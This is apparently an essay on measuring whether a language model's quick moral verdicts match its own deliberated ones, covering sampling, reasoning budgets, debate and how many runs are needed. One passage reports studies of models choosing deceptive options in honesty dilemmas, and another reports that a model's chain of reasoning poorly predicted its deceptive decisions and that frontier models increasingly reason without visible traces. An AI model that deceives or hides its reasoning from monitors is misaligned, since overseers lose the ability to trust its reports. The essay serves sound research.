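# Using a model's deliberated moral verdicts as a reference for its quick ones: sampling, wording and scoring

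## What a deliberation-based reference is and what has to be estimated

When users ask large language models moral questions, such as whether a friend behaved badly or whether it is acceptable to break a promise to a client, the models often give a quick verdict with little or no reasoning first. Researchers usually assess these quick verdicts by comparing them with human answers. They can instead compare them with the verdicts that the same model reaches after reasoning about each case at length, or that a strengthened version of it reaches when given more time, more copies of itself or a round of criticism.

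A model that reasons about the same case twice may reach two different verdicts, and a small change in the wording can also change the verdict. An evaluator who wants to use deliberated verdicts as a reference therefore has to estimate that reference first.

### Why compare a model with itself

Few moral questions have a known correct answer, so evaluators have mostly used human judgment as the reference. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 papers on the moral competence of language models and found that 52 scored models against some reference standard, such as crowd workers' labels or expert judgments. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) gives the usual rationale that human judgment is the best available proxy where no ground truth exists. That argument is sensible, but the proxy has some well-documented faults.

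One is that people disagree. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) reports on three annotators who each chose the preferable action in 100 everyday dilemmas. Any two of them agreed on only 65% to 69% of the cases, compared with about 50% expected from coin flips. Carelessness probably doesn't explain this, because the same annotators agreed almost perfectly on which action was best for the person in the story. Annotators agree more on clearer cases. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik et al., 2026) reports 88% agreement among its annotators on 500 curated items, but still treats the majority label as a convenient point of comparison and not as moral truth.

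People also make mistakes. For *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025), an independent expert reviewed social media posts in which AI models had found far more moral content than human annotators had, and sided with the AI in most cases. The researchers picked those posts because of the disagreement, so the result is only weak evidence of how often annotators err overall. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) re-examined the checklists that professional philosophers had written for the MoReBench benchmark and found that 44% of them broke the benchmark's own rule about how general the items should be. Rewriting the checklists to follow the rule raised the models' scores by 18.4 points on average, so a good part of the models' apparent weakness in moral reasoning came from the checklists.

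A reference built from human answers also depends on whose answers it uses. Delphi, an early model for moral judgment, learned from 1.75 million human judgments. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that most came from educated crowd workers in the United States, which drew criticism. Snoswell and colleagues think a broader sample would not solve the problem. Reasonable people disagree about most complex moral problems, so combining a group's answers into one answer key requires a rule. Different rules produce different keys, and nothing determines which rule to use.

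Using a model's own deliberated verdicts as the reference avoids these problems, but it changes the question from whether the model agrees with people to whether its quick answers agree with its slow ones. The idea has a precedent in work on human judgment. The project page *Predicting Slow Judgments*, from the research organisation Ought, defines slow judgments as those that need time and resources, up to five hours each, and proposes using many quick judgments as noisy substitutes for them. A 2018 study of fast and slow human judgments explored this approach.

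*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) is the closest precedent with language models. In one of its 248 scenarios, Dana works in a hospital's office. The hospital will lose a bonus, and Dana will be out of a job, unless the average emergency-room wait falls below thirty minutes. The true average is thirty-eight. In one call, the model reads about Dana in the third person, reasons in free text, and names the option it judges right. In a separate call, the prompt casts the model as Dana and allows only a one-letter reply. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, consistently judged that Dana should enter thirty-eight, yet 20 of its 32 one-letter replies entered twenty-nine. About one time in five across the scenarios that passed screening, it took the action it had judged wrong. The two calls differ in point of view as well as in deliberation, so this gap does not measure the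 effect of deliberation alone.

Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, isolated the effect of reasoning better. Five models answered the same 100 scenarios under the same prompt, once with reasoning off or minimal and once with it on, and Madur used no answer key. Turning reasoning on changed between 1% and 9% of the verdicts, depending on the model. Quick and deliberated verdicts should therefore agree on most ordinary test cases, and the cases of interest are those where they differ.

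### From single answers to a reference

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token and draws one of them at random, which is called sampling. An early draw can change the reasoning that follows and therefore the verdict.

Temperature controls how much chance enters the draw. According to the programming site Real Python, the software divides the model's raw scores by the temperature before converting them into probabilities, so a low value favours the likeliest tokens and a high value spreads the draws out. Anthropic, which develops Claude, warns in its documentation that even a temperature of zero does not make results fully deterministic. Real Python also reports that Anthropic's interface rejects any value other than 1.0 for models released after Claude Opus 4.6, so the temperature cannot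 be lowered for those models.

A reasoning mode lets the model write out intermediate reasoning before it answers. Developers usually let the user set how much the model reasons. For example, Anthropic's documentation page *Steering thinking* lists effort levels from "low", at which Claude skips reasoning on simple tasks, to "max", at which it always reasons and has no limit on depth.

Amplification means giving a model extra resources so that it may judge better than it would alone. The resources can be more reasoning, more copies of the model, a step in which the model criticises its own draft, or a debate between copies. Ought pairs amplification with distillation, which trains a fast system to predict the amplified system's judgments. Comparing quick verdicts with amplified ones is a natural way to check the progress of this training.

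A *question* is one moral case with a fixed set of possible answers. A *quick verdict* is the answer a model gives with reasoning switched off or set to the minimum. A *run* is one independent episode of extended reasoning, critique or discussion that ends in one answer, and that answer is a *deliberated verdict*. Runs are independent when each starts without access to the conclusions of earlier runs. A debate among five copies that ends in a single answer counts as one run rather than five, because the copies have influenced each other.

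The *verdict share* of an answer is the probability that a run gives it. An evaluator can't observe this probability directly but can estimate it from a sample. If *k* out of *n* runs end in "permissible", the estimated share of "permissible" is *k*/*n*. The shares of all the answers to a question form its *verdict distribution*. The answer with the largest share is the *majority verdict*, even if it has only a plurality. The *reference* is the summary of many deliberated verdicts against which the evaluator scores the quick ones. It may be a majority verdict or a whole distribution.

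The reference is an estimate of the verdicts a specified deliberation procedure would return over unlimited runs. The specification covers the model version, the instructions, the wording of the question, the temperature, the amount of reasoning, and any critique or debate. Changing one of these may change the share of runs that return each verdict, in which case the evaluator is estimating a different quantity. Similarly, a larger sample in an opinion poll brings the estimate closer to the population's answer to that questionnaire, but it can't show how people would have answered a different one. Because the reference describes the output of a procedure, it would be misleading to call it what the model "really" believes.

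### Three claims that a high score might support

Suppose a model's quick verdicts agree with its reference on 95% of questions. Someone could take that number as evidence for any of three claims:

- the quick verdicts match the deliberated ones;
- the deliberated verdicts are stable, so that repeating the whole procedure would give much the same reference;
- the deliberated verdicts are morally right.

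The score measures how well the model's quick verdicts match its deliberated ones. Stability has to be estimated separately, by repeating runs and varying the wording. A deliberation-based reference can measure both, but it can't measure whether the verdicts are right, because the procedure includes no outside standard of rightness. A model that reaches the same wrong verdict quickly, after deliberation and on every repetition will get a perfect score.

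A model's moral verdicts can become more stable without becoming more accurate. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small Google model, Gemma-4 4B, to produce better moral arguments by having it compare its own arguments in pairs and rewarding the winners. Training reduced the share of ambiguous dilemmas on which reversing the order of the two options changed the model's verdict from 14.3% to 6.6%. But the model still sided with whichever party was telling the story about as often (45.3% before, 44.0% after), and its accuracy at picking the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. These results come from one small model and concern stability under reordering, not across repeated runs, but they are enough to show that an evaluator cannot infer that a verdict is right because it is stable.

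### Is the slower verdict a better one?

Agreement with a model's deliberated verdicts is informative only if deliberation improves moral judgment. Philosophers have long argued that it does. In the method of reflective equilibrium, a person starts from *considered* judgments and adjusts particular judgments and general principles until they support each other. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) describes considered judgments as the moral intuitions that remain after filtering out those affected by haste, duress, self-interest or cognitive error. A language model is not under duress, but it can misread a case or overlook a fact, and reasoning gives it a chance to notice.

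Reasoning also leaves room for more considerations. Zhu and Lazar found that three leading models mentioned about 70% of the content of the philosophers' checklists when they wrote an open-ended analysis of a case. When the same models had to write a checklist of their own, they covered 84% to 89%. The models evidently had relevant points available that their ordinary answers left out, and a one-word verdict displays none of them. (Listing a consideration is not the same as weighing it well, of course.)

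There is also some evidence from verdicts. Madur included ten cases that each came in three versions, differing only in details such as a person's race, age or nationality. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave inconsistent verdicts in three of the ten cases with reasoning off and in one with reasoning on. GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5 each went from two to one, and no model got worse. The numbers are tiny, but reflection ought to reduce this kind of error.

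The first objection to using deliberated verdicts as a reference is that they may be rationalizations. A model may settle on an answer early and spend the rest of its reasoning defending it. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tests for this by counting a model as committing early if it leans towards a verdict in the first third of its analysis, before it has examined the other side. Madur also found that reasoning changed the ethical theory a model named as its basis on 9% to 19% of scenarios, and that in all five models it changed the theory more often than the verdict. This could happen because the reasoning was justifying a fixed conclusion or because most of the quick verdicts were fine to begin with, so the result does not settle whether the models were rationalizing.

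Shared bias is harder to deal with. The quick and deliberated verdicts come from the same network, so a prejudice in the network can shape both. *Cognitive Mapping of Learning by Thinking Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that more thinking may not help, because a bias that agrees with everything else the model produces creates no internal conflict to prompt a revision. Extra copies of the same model share the bias too. *The Mirror Loop* (2025) concludes more generally that reflection improves reliability only when accompanied by verification, such as an experiment, human feedback or a formal proof. Of these, usually only human feedback is available for moral questions, and the self-reference was meant to do without it.

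Evidence on whether reasoning brings a model closer to its own values is mixed. Reblitz-Richardson found that in both models whose actions departed from their judgments, reasoning about the stakes moved the action back towards the judgment. But where following a written rule would harm an absent third party, reasoning still pushed OLMo-3 towards the rule. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026), the responses of GPT-4o, by now an old model, matched its stated values slightly less often with explicit reasoning (a rate of 0.42) than without it (0.45). On *VAL-Bench* (2025), which tests whether a model keeps to the same beliefs, only the Qwen3 models gained meaningfully from reasoning.

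Whether reflection improves moral verdicts probably depends on the model and the kind of case, so an evaluator should not assume that it does. Comparing quick verdicts with settled deliberated ones is still useful, because when the two conflict, at least one of them is mistaken or the question is closer than either suggests. The evaluator can therefore identify cases to examine without asking human raters.

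### A running example

Consider an evaluator with 200 dilemmas, each with two possible answers, "permissible" and "not permissible". Three of them will serve as illustrations throughout.

In *Spare Key*, a neighbour uses a spare key to enter a flat and shut off a leaking pipe while the owner is abroad and out of reach. In *Letter*, a manager writes a recommendation for a former employee and leaves out an old warning for lateness. In *Diary*, a parent reads a teenager's diary after the teenager has stopped going to school. Suppose that, under one fixed deliberation procedure, the true shares of "permissible" verdicts are 0.95, 0.70 and 0.50, respectively. These figures are invented so that we can check how close an estimate comes. A real evaluator would never see the true shares.

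How often would two single runs agree? On *Letter*, both runs say "permissible" with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and both say "not permissible" with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The total is 0.58. Two runs of the same model, under the same procedure, on the same question, agree only 58% of the time. The same sum gives the other two rows:

| Dilemma | True share of "permissible" | Chance that two runs agree |
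|---|---|---|
| *Spare Key* | 0.95 | 90.5% |
| *Letter* | 0.70 | 58% |
| *Diary* | 0.50 | 50% |

Using a single run as the answer key therefore introduces scoring errors. Suppose a model's quick verdict on *Letter* is always "permissible", which is also the majority verdict. A key made from one run will still mark it wrong 30% of the time, and those errors come entirely from the key.

Verdicts on real test sets may vary less than those on *Letter*. Madur ran each of 100 scenarios three times in each condition, and the verdict varied on at most 7 of them. If all 100 had been like *Spare Key*, about 14 would have varied, so most must have been more stable than *Spare Key*. But a set with a low average can still include a few questions like *Letter* and *Diary*, and those are the questions on which a reference built from one run goes wrong.

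To build a better reference, the evaluator has to make six choices in order. The first is the kind and length of deliberation, which determine the shares to be estimated. A debate between two copies, for example, may well give *Letter* a different share than one copy reasoning alone. The second is the number of runs for each question, which affects the risk that the estimated majority verdict differs from the one unlimited runs would give. The third is which wordings to use, since a share of 0.70 under one phrasing may be 0.55 under another. The fourth is how to summarize the results, which for *Letter* could be simply "permissible" or the full 70–30 distribution. The fifth is a rule for questions like *Diary*, where no answer takes a settled lead, preferably written down before the evaluator sees any scores. The sixth is how to score the quick verdicts, with a correction for errors in the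 reference itself.

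## Choosing the kind and length of deliberation

The evaluator should write down the settings for both the quick and the deliberated verdicts before collecting any. Someone who chooses the settings afterwards can easily pick the ones that make a model look consistent, even without meaning to.

### What to fix before sampling

An evaluator should first record the model version, because a provider can update a model without changing its name. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) collected 1.35 million answers to 20 moral dilemmas from ten models, and counted the model version, the form of the request and the date as parts of the system under study. An evaluator should also record the form of the request and the date, and collect the quick and deliberated verdicts in the same period.

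The quick setting needs as much care as the slow one. In Madur's experiment, the lowest setting of Gemini 3 Flash was "minimal", at which the model still reasons a little. Some models can't turn reasoning off. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, a study of cognitive biases, Kraishan (2026) asked DeepSeek-R1 and the thinking version of Qwen3 for zero reasoning tokens, but both used more than 1,000 on average. Such models have no quick verdict in the sense used here. Kraishan substituted non-reasoning models from the same families, which is reasonable for comparing types of model. But a substitute has different weights, so its agreement with DeepSeek-R1 would not show whether DeepSeek-R1 agrees with itself.

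The answer format can also let reasoning into a quick verdict. If the explanation comes before the verdict, it acts as a short chain of reasoning that can influence the verdict. Madur's prompt avoids this by putting the verdict first and the two or three sentences of explanation after it.

A model with web search may find what philosophers or newspaper columnists have written about a similar case, and the reference would then partly reflect human opinion. It makes sense to leave tools off for dilemmas that state all the relevant facts. If a verdict depends on an outside fact, such as whether a medicine is dangerous, the evaluator can put that fact in the question, so the model has it for both the quick and the deliberated verdict.

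That leaves the form of the deliberation and its length.

### One chain, self-critique or a group

The simplest form of deliberation is one long chain of reasoning. The model gets the same question and instructions as in the quick setting. Only the reasoning changes, so the evaluator can attribute a difference in verdicts to it.

A self-critique prompt that requires a model to find fault with its draft may cause it to abandon a sound verdict. The prompt should therefore allow the model to keep its verdict, and the evaluator should check how often critique reverses verdicts that were nearly unanimous beforehand.

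It also matters whether the critique is applied to the reasoning or to the final reply. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* tested an auditing system that compares the values expressed in a text with a target profile and then rewrites the text. Rewriting the final reply improved the match with the model's stated values more, and more reliably, than rewriting the reasoning. Part of this gain probably comes from the design, since the auditor worked towards much the same thing the score measured. Still, the result suggests that a correction made during the reasoning may not carry over to the answer.

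Group discussion changes more than the amount of thinking. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) tested whether copies of a model make different moral judgments in a group than alone. They gave six models, including GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3, classic dilemmas in which breaking a moral rule produces a greater overall benefit. In the solo condition, one copy reasoned about the dilemma and rated how acceptable the act was from 1 to 7. In the group condition, two or three copies discussed it for six rounds, with instructions to work towards a shared judgment. Each copy then reflected privately and gave a final rating.

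The groups were more willing to break the rule in personal dilemmas, where someone must harm another person directly, for example by pushing one person to save five. In these dilemmas, the odds of a rating above any given point on the scale were about 1.8 times as high for groups as for models alone. Ratings did not change significantly in impersonal dilemmas, such as whether to flip a switch that will kill one person to save many. All six models shifted, but GPT-4.1's shift was significant only in groups of three.

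A group reference would therefore differ systematically from a single-chain reference for the same model, and drawing more runs would not remove the difference. Whether the groups judged better depends on one's moral theory. Keshmirian and colleagues treat the shift as a safety concern, but a utilitarian might welcome some of it. The models tested are older, so the size of the shift may differ in current ones.

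The rules of the discussion matter too. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. They chose the 1,000 posts on which commenters disagreed most, then had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debate who was to blame for up to four rounds.

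When two models answered at the same time and saw each other's answers only afterwards, GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in only 3.1% of its debates with Claude and 0.6% of those with Gemini, while the other two models changed theirs in 28% to 41%. When the models spoke in turn, GPT-4.1 became the most conformist of the three. GPT-4.1 and Claude agreed in the first round nearly 90% of the time if Claude spoke first, compared with about 40% if GPT-4.1 did. Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each debate only once, so the outcome for any single post may be chance, but chance does not explain differences this large across 1,000 posts.

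It is hard to check whether discussion improves answers to moral questions, but *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) measured its effect on questions with known answers. A simple vote on the initial answers from copies of a Qwen model was 88.0% accurate, and discussion among the copies raised accuracy to 89.2%. The gain was similar for a Gemma model and indistinguishable from zero for a Llama model. When the initial majority was wrong, the Qwen and Llama groups ended up unanimous on the wrong answer 76% of the time, compared with 54% and 43% when the copies could not communicate. Voting among independent runs therefore gave most of the benefit of using several copies, and unanimity after discussion was a poor sign that the answer was right.

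For most purposes, the best default is many independent runs, each a single long chain of reasoning. Evaluators who care about group deliberation, perhaps because the model will work in a team, can build a second reference from it and report the two separately. They should fix the number of copies, the number of rounds, the speaking order and how the discussion reaches one verdict.

### How much difference length makes

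The idea of recording a judgment at several lengths of deliberation comes from research on people. In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) asked volunteers for fast, medium and slow estimates of the probability that a statement was true. For statements that required a rough calculation, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms, participants had 15 seconds for a first answer, a further 60 seconds to revise it, and then another 180. For claims by politicians and other public figures, which participants could research online, the three periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds.

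Slow answers were more accurate than fast ones, but by less than the researchers had hoped. Variation between people was also hard to tell from noise, and the researchers could not rule out that the best two-thirds of the participants were all equally skilled. For future work, they recommended collecting many more answers per person and using tasks that need more thought, on which a little extra work makes the answer a little better.

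Both recommendations apply to models. If the test questions are too easy, extra reasoning will appear to do nothing. Without repeated answers, an evaluator can't separate a real change from random variation. Repeating a question works better with models than with people, because people remember their previous answer, while a model can start each run afresh.

Madur's experiment is the most direct test of how reasoning affects moral verdicts. It used 100 scenarios: 15 trolley problems, 25 cases based on moral foundations such as loyalty and fairness, 20 paraphrased cases, 30 cases with varied demographic details, and 10 contemporary dilemmas on topics such as autonomous weapons. The table shows how often turning on reasoning changed a model's majority answer, out of three answers per scenario.

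| Model | Mean reasoning tokens per call | Verdicts that changed (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% (0–3%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% (2–11%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% (0–3%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% (3–14%) |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9% (4–15%) |

The amount of reasoning varied 80-fold between models. Claude could use up to 1,024 tokens but used 33, about the length of a long sentence, so its 1% change rate is very weak evidence of how deliberation would affect its verdicts. Length doesn't explain the whole pattern, since Gemini used six times as many tokens as GPT-5.5 but changed fewer verdicts. Some of the changes are probably noise, because the majority of three verdicts can differ by chance from the majority of another three.

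Madur also looked at whether reasoning made the models agree more with each other. All five gave the same quick verdict on 79 scenarios and disagreed on the other 21. On those 21, an average of 5.4 of the ten possible pairs of models agreed without reasoning and 6.7 with it. Agreement rose on ten scenarios, fell on four and stayed the same on seven. Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, rose from 0.08 to 0.23. The 95% interval for the increase runs from −0.05 to 0.36, so the data are compatible with a slight fall and with a large rise. Selecting scenarios because the models disagreed on them also favours an apparent rise. On four of the 79 scenarios where the quick verdicts were unanimous, one model dissented with reasoning.

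The percentages in the table add up to about 25 changed verdicts across the five models. Four of these are the new dissenters' verdicts. Unless all five models switched together on some scenario, which seems unlikely, the other 21 or so fell on the disputed scenarios. So about one verdict in five changed on the disputed scenarios, and about one in a hundred on the rest. A test set of mostly easy cases would therefore make almost any budget look sufficient.

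Other comparisons also find small average effects, and not always in the expected direction. *Pseudo-Deliberation* compared the values that models said they would encourage with the values in the advice they then gave. On its scale, perfect agreement scores 1 and random labels score about 0.30. In the slow-thinking condition, the prompt asked for four written steps of reasoning, but the researchers did not switch on a reasoning mode. Slow thinking lowered the score for GPT-4o (as noted earlier), Llama-3.1-8B (from 0.477 to 0.432) and Qwen3-8B (from 0.442 to 0.399), and raised it for Gemini 3 Flash (from 0.477 to 0.498). The score concerns advice rather than verdicts, but these results are a reason not to assume that each extra step brings a model closer to the values it states.

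Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, added details to moral dilemmas, such as making the person in need a relative instead of a stranger, and measured how far this moved models towards breaking a rule. They repeated the test with reasoning on in GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-8B. In five of six comparisons, reasoning changed the average effect of the added detail by no more than 1.5 percentage points and barely changed the average probability of breaking the rule. In the sixth, where Qwen3-8B was given a detail that spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, reasoning reduced the effect from 17.5 to 11.6 points. Because these averages combine rises and falls, the results for individual dilemmas may still have changed a good deal in opposite directions.

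Newer models don't necessarily change their stance more when they deliberate. Huang scored each model's stance on a scale from −1 to 1, and setting Claude Opus 5 to maximum reasoning shifted its stance by only 0.06.

The kind of reasoning may matter more than the amount. Kraishan tested anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift towards a number that appears in the question. Longer reasoning did not reliably reduce anchoring, but a one-line instruction to restate the numbers before answering reduced it on all five test items. With so few items, that result fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057). Anchoring is not a moral judgment, but an evaluator should not expect a larger reasoning budget to make up for a poor choice of procedure.

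### Testing whether the budget is large enough

Since the effect of length varies so much, the evaluator has to measure it for the model and questions at hand. A practical method is to keep doubling the budget until the verdict distributions stop changing:

1. Choose a starting budget, such as 1,000 tokens, and an *equivalence margin*, which is the largest average change that would not matter for the planned use.
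2. Draw fresh runs on the same questions at 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, and change nothing else.
3. At each doubling, measure how far the verdict distribution of each question moved, and average over the questions.
4. Stop once the change, with its uncertainty included, lies inside the margin for two doublings in a row. The smallest budget in that stretch is enough.

The table below shows how this might look for the three dilemmas of the running example if the evaluator knew the true shares of "permissible". The last column is the square root of the average squared change. Squaring keeps rises and falls from cancelling out.

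| Budget (tokens) | *Spare Key* | *Letter* | *Diary* | Change from previous budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.62 | – |
| 2,000 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.115 |
| 4,000 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.016 |
| 8,000 | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.010 |

With a margin of 0.05, the first doubling fails and the next two pass, so 2,000 tokens are enough. A plain average of the signed changes would have missed the change at the first doubling, because *Letter* rose by 15 points, *Diary* fell by 12 and *Spare Key* rose by 5, which averages to a rise of less than 3 points.

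Two doublings are required because little change after one may be luck, or the model may not have used the extra budget. Small changes in the same direction can also add up, so it is worth checking whether the verdicts at the first and last of these budgets, here 2,000 and 8,000 tokens, differ by less than the same margin.

A real evaluator sees estimated shares, and these differ even when nothing has changed. If the true share for *Letter* is 0.70 at both budgets, two sets of 20 runs will typically give estimates about 12 points apart. Averaging such differences over many questions would suggest a large change where there is none. The remedy is to subtract the part that chance explains. If *a* and *b* are the estimated shares at the two budgets, each from *n* runs, the corrected squared change is

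(*a* − *b*)² − *a*(1 − *a*)/(*n* − 1) − *b*(1 − *b*)/(*n* − 1).

Suppose that 14 of 20 runs on *Letter* end in "permissible" at one budget and 11 of 20 at the next. The raw squared change is 0.0225, the two corrections add up to 0.0241, and the result is slightly below zero. In other words, a 15-point difference is no more than chance would produce with so few runs. A negative value for one question is nothing to worry about, because only the average over all the questions matters. (With more than two answers, the evaluator applies the formula to each answer and takes half the sum.)

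To account for uncertainty in the average, the evaluator can draw 200 dilemmas at random from the original 200, with repeats allowed, recompute the average, and do this a few thousand times. The doubling passes if at least 95% of these averages are below the squared margin, which is 0.0025 for a margin of 0.05.

An average can hide a few large changes. If ten of the 200 dilemmas each moved by 20 points and the rest stayed the same, the overall change would be about 0.045 and the doubling could pass. The evaluator should also list the questions whose majority verdict changed and do new runs on them at both budgets to check whether the changes are real.

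If an ordinary significance test finds no significant difference between two budgets, that does not show that the verdicts have converged. In the *Letter* example with 14 and 11 runs out of 20, the difference is not significant, but the 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 45 points to a rise of 15, so the data are compatible with both no change and a reversal of the majority verdict. An evaluator could also get "no significant difference" at almost any budget by drawing very few runs. In an equivalence test, drawing fewer runs widens the interval until it no longer fits inside the margin, so a lack of data counts against convergence.

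In Madur's result on the disputed scenarios, the interval for the change in agreement includes both zero and an increase of 0.36, so we can't conclude that reasoning made no difference.

The equivalence test pools the questions because testing a single question would take many runs. To show that the share for *Letter* changed by less than 10 points, an evaluator would need more than 100 runs at each budget, even if the two estimates were identical. The next section covers the separate problem of how many runs each question needs for its own majority verdict.

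### Checking what the model did with its budget

The doubling test assumes that a larger budget produces more reasoning, and often it doesn't. Kraishan requested three ceilings from four reasoning models and logged the tokens they used:

| Model | Ceiling of 1,024 | Ceiling of 4,096 | Ceiling of 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 437 | 575 | 620 |
| GPT-5.1 | 116 | 118 | 118 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,555 | 1,605 | 1,617 |
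| Qwen3 (thinking version) | 1,321 | 1,440 | 1,436 |

Claude stayed within all three ceilings on reasoning and never came near the larger ones. GPT-5.1 accepts only effort levels, so the service that relayed the requests converted the ceilings to levels, all of which produced the same amount of reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 did not stay within the ceilings, and 79% of DeepSeek-R1's calls exceeded the lowest one.

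On GPT-5.1, a doubling test with these ceilings would have passed almost perfectly, because both runs would have followed the same procedure. The evaluator should therefore record the reasoning tokens of every run and treat a doubling as real only if actual use rises substantially. If it doesn't, the evaluator can try the provider's own effort levels or ask for longer reasoning in the prompt, though changing the prompt also changes the procedure. If the model still doesn't reason for longer, the evaluator can claim only that its verdicts are stable up to the length it does use.

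The opposite problem is truncation, where the model reaches the cap before it has finished. In one experiment, Reblitz-Richardson gave two small models 512 tokens to reason about what was at stake before they acted. Llama-3.1-8B finished within the limit in 90% of its runs, but OLMo-3 did so in only 8%, so most of OLMo-3's verdicts came from unfinished deliberation.

It is better to raise the cap until nearly all runs finish, and to report the percentage that do, than to discard truncated runs. Runs that weigh more considerations tend to be longer, so discarding the truncated ones would over-represent short and perhaps one-sided reasoning. The cap should also leave room for the answer. Kraishan found in a pilot that long deliberation could cut off the visible answer, and so reserved a fixed number of tokens for it.

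Reblitz-Richardson's experiment also had a comparison condition in which the models had the same budget but only restated the situation in detail, without evaluating it. When they reasoned about the stakes instead, Llama-3.1 departed from its own judgment about 30% as much as it did in the comparison condition, and OLMo-3 about 72% as much. So the content of the reasoning mattered, not just its length. OLMo-3 may have benefited less because its reasoning was often incomplete, though the two models also differ in other ways.

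It also helps to know when the verdict settles within a run. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models dilemmas in which being honest means losing something, such as missing out on a raise by admitting that a teammate did the work. They told several open-weight models to reason for 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences, and the models generally became more honest the longer they reasoned. Gemini 3 Flash also became more honest with reasoning, but the difference between low, medium and high reasoning levels was negligible. An amount of reasoning that is enough for one model may be far too little for another.

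The researchers stopped the reasoning after each sentence and forced the model to choose, to see when its answer settled. In cases where reasoning had changed the answer, the models' answers settled long before the reasoning ended. An evaluator can do the same on a sample of runs, for example by forcing a verdict a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through. Evans and colleagues did something similar with people. If the verdict usually settles by the halfway point, a larger reasoning budget will probably add little. If it is still changing near the end, the budget is too small or the options are very closely balanced.

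Reading the reasoning can't replace this check. Yuan and colleagues gave another model Gemma 3 27B's reasoning with the decision cut off and asked it to predict the decision. It predicted about 97% of the honest decisions correctly but only 53% of the deceptive ones, which is close to guessing.

A verdict that settles early within each run can still vary between runs. On *Diary*, every run might settle within ten sentences, with half the runs reaching "permissible" and half reaching the opposite verdict. Longer reasoning would not resolve that split, and sampling more runs would only give a more precise estimate of it.

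### What a plateau leaves open

When the distributions stop changing, more reasoning of the same kind is unlikely to alter the reference much, but the verdicts may still be wrong. A model that overlooks the teenager's interest in privacy at 2,000 tokens may also overlook it at 8,000, and the test will show a plateau. Another form of deliberation might lead to different verdicts, as it did for the groups in Keshmirian and colleagues' experiment.

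Switching off written reasoning doesn't guarantee that a model's quick verdict involves no reasoning. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. In much smaller models, Yuan and colleagues found that the instruction to deliberate was often enough to flip an answer to the honest option before the model had written any reasoning.

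"Quick" therefore describes a setting, and the amount of thought behind the answer is unknown. If a model's quick and deliberated verdicts agree on 98% of questions, the questions may have needed no deliberation, or the model may have done much of it internally before answering. Token counts don't show which. This matters most when comparing an older model with a newer one, whose quick verdicts may match its reference more closely only because it does more of its reasoning without writing it down.

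## How many runs each question needs

After fixing the procedure and the wording of each question, an evaluator chooses how many runs to draw. If there are too few, chance can change the majority verdict. The *reference error* is the probability that the estimated majority verdict differs from the one unlimited runs would give. If the runs are independent, the evaluator can calculate it from the verdict shares and the number of runs.

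### The precision of an estimated share

In *Letter*, each run ends in "permissible" with probability *p* = 0.70. Score a run 1 if it ends that way and 0 if it doesn't. The variance of one score, meaning its average squared distance from *p*, is *p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*², which simplifies to *p*(1 − *p*), or 0.21. The variances of independent runs add up, so the total over *n* runs has variance *np*(1 − *p*). Dividing the total by *n* gives the estimated share and divides the variance by *n*², which leaves

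*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*.

The square root of this variance is the standard error, the typical distance between the estimated share and the true one. For *Letter* it is about 14 percentage points with 10 runs, 10 points with 20 and 5 points with 100. Halving the error requires four times as many runs, and a 95% interval of plus or minus 5 points requires about 320 runs.

The formula assumes that the runs are independent, which seems safe for separate runs of one prompt. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, analysed five sessions in which a small model attempted each of 500 mathematics problems 256 times. The success rate on a problem varied between sessions barely more than chance would produce (a correlation of 0.0007). Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe (2026) point out in *Realized versus Population Reliability* that runs that also share something else, such as an opening stretch of reasoning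 or a particular wording, support conclusions only about what they share.

### How often the majority is wrong

An evaluator who needs only the majority verdict can manage with fewer runs, because it doesn't matter whether the share is 0.65 or 0.75 as long as it is above one half. With three runs on *Letter*, the sample majority is wrong if at least two of them end in "not permissible". The probability of exactly two is 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 = 0.189, and the probability of three is 0.3³ = 0.027, so the reference error is 21.6%. The same sum for other shares and numbers of runs gives this table:

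| True share of the majority verdict | Error with 3 runs | Error with 5 runs | Error with 15 runs | Runs for 5% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.7% | 0.1% | under 0.1% | 1 |
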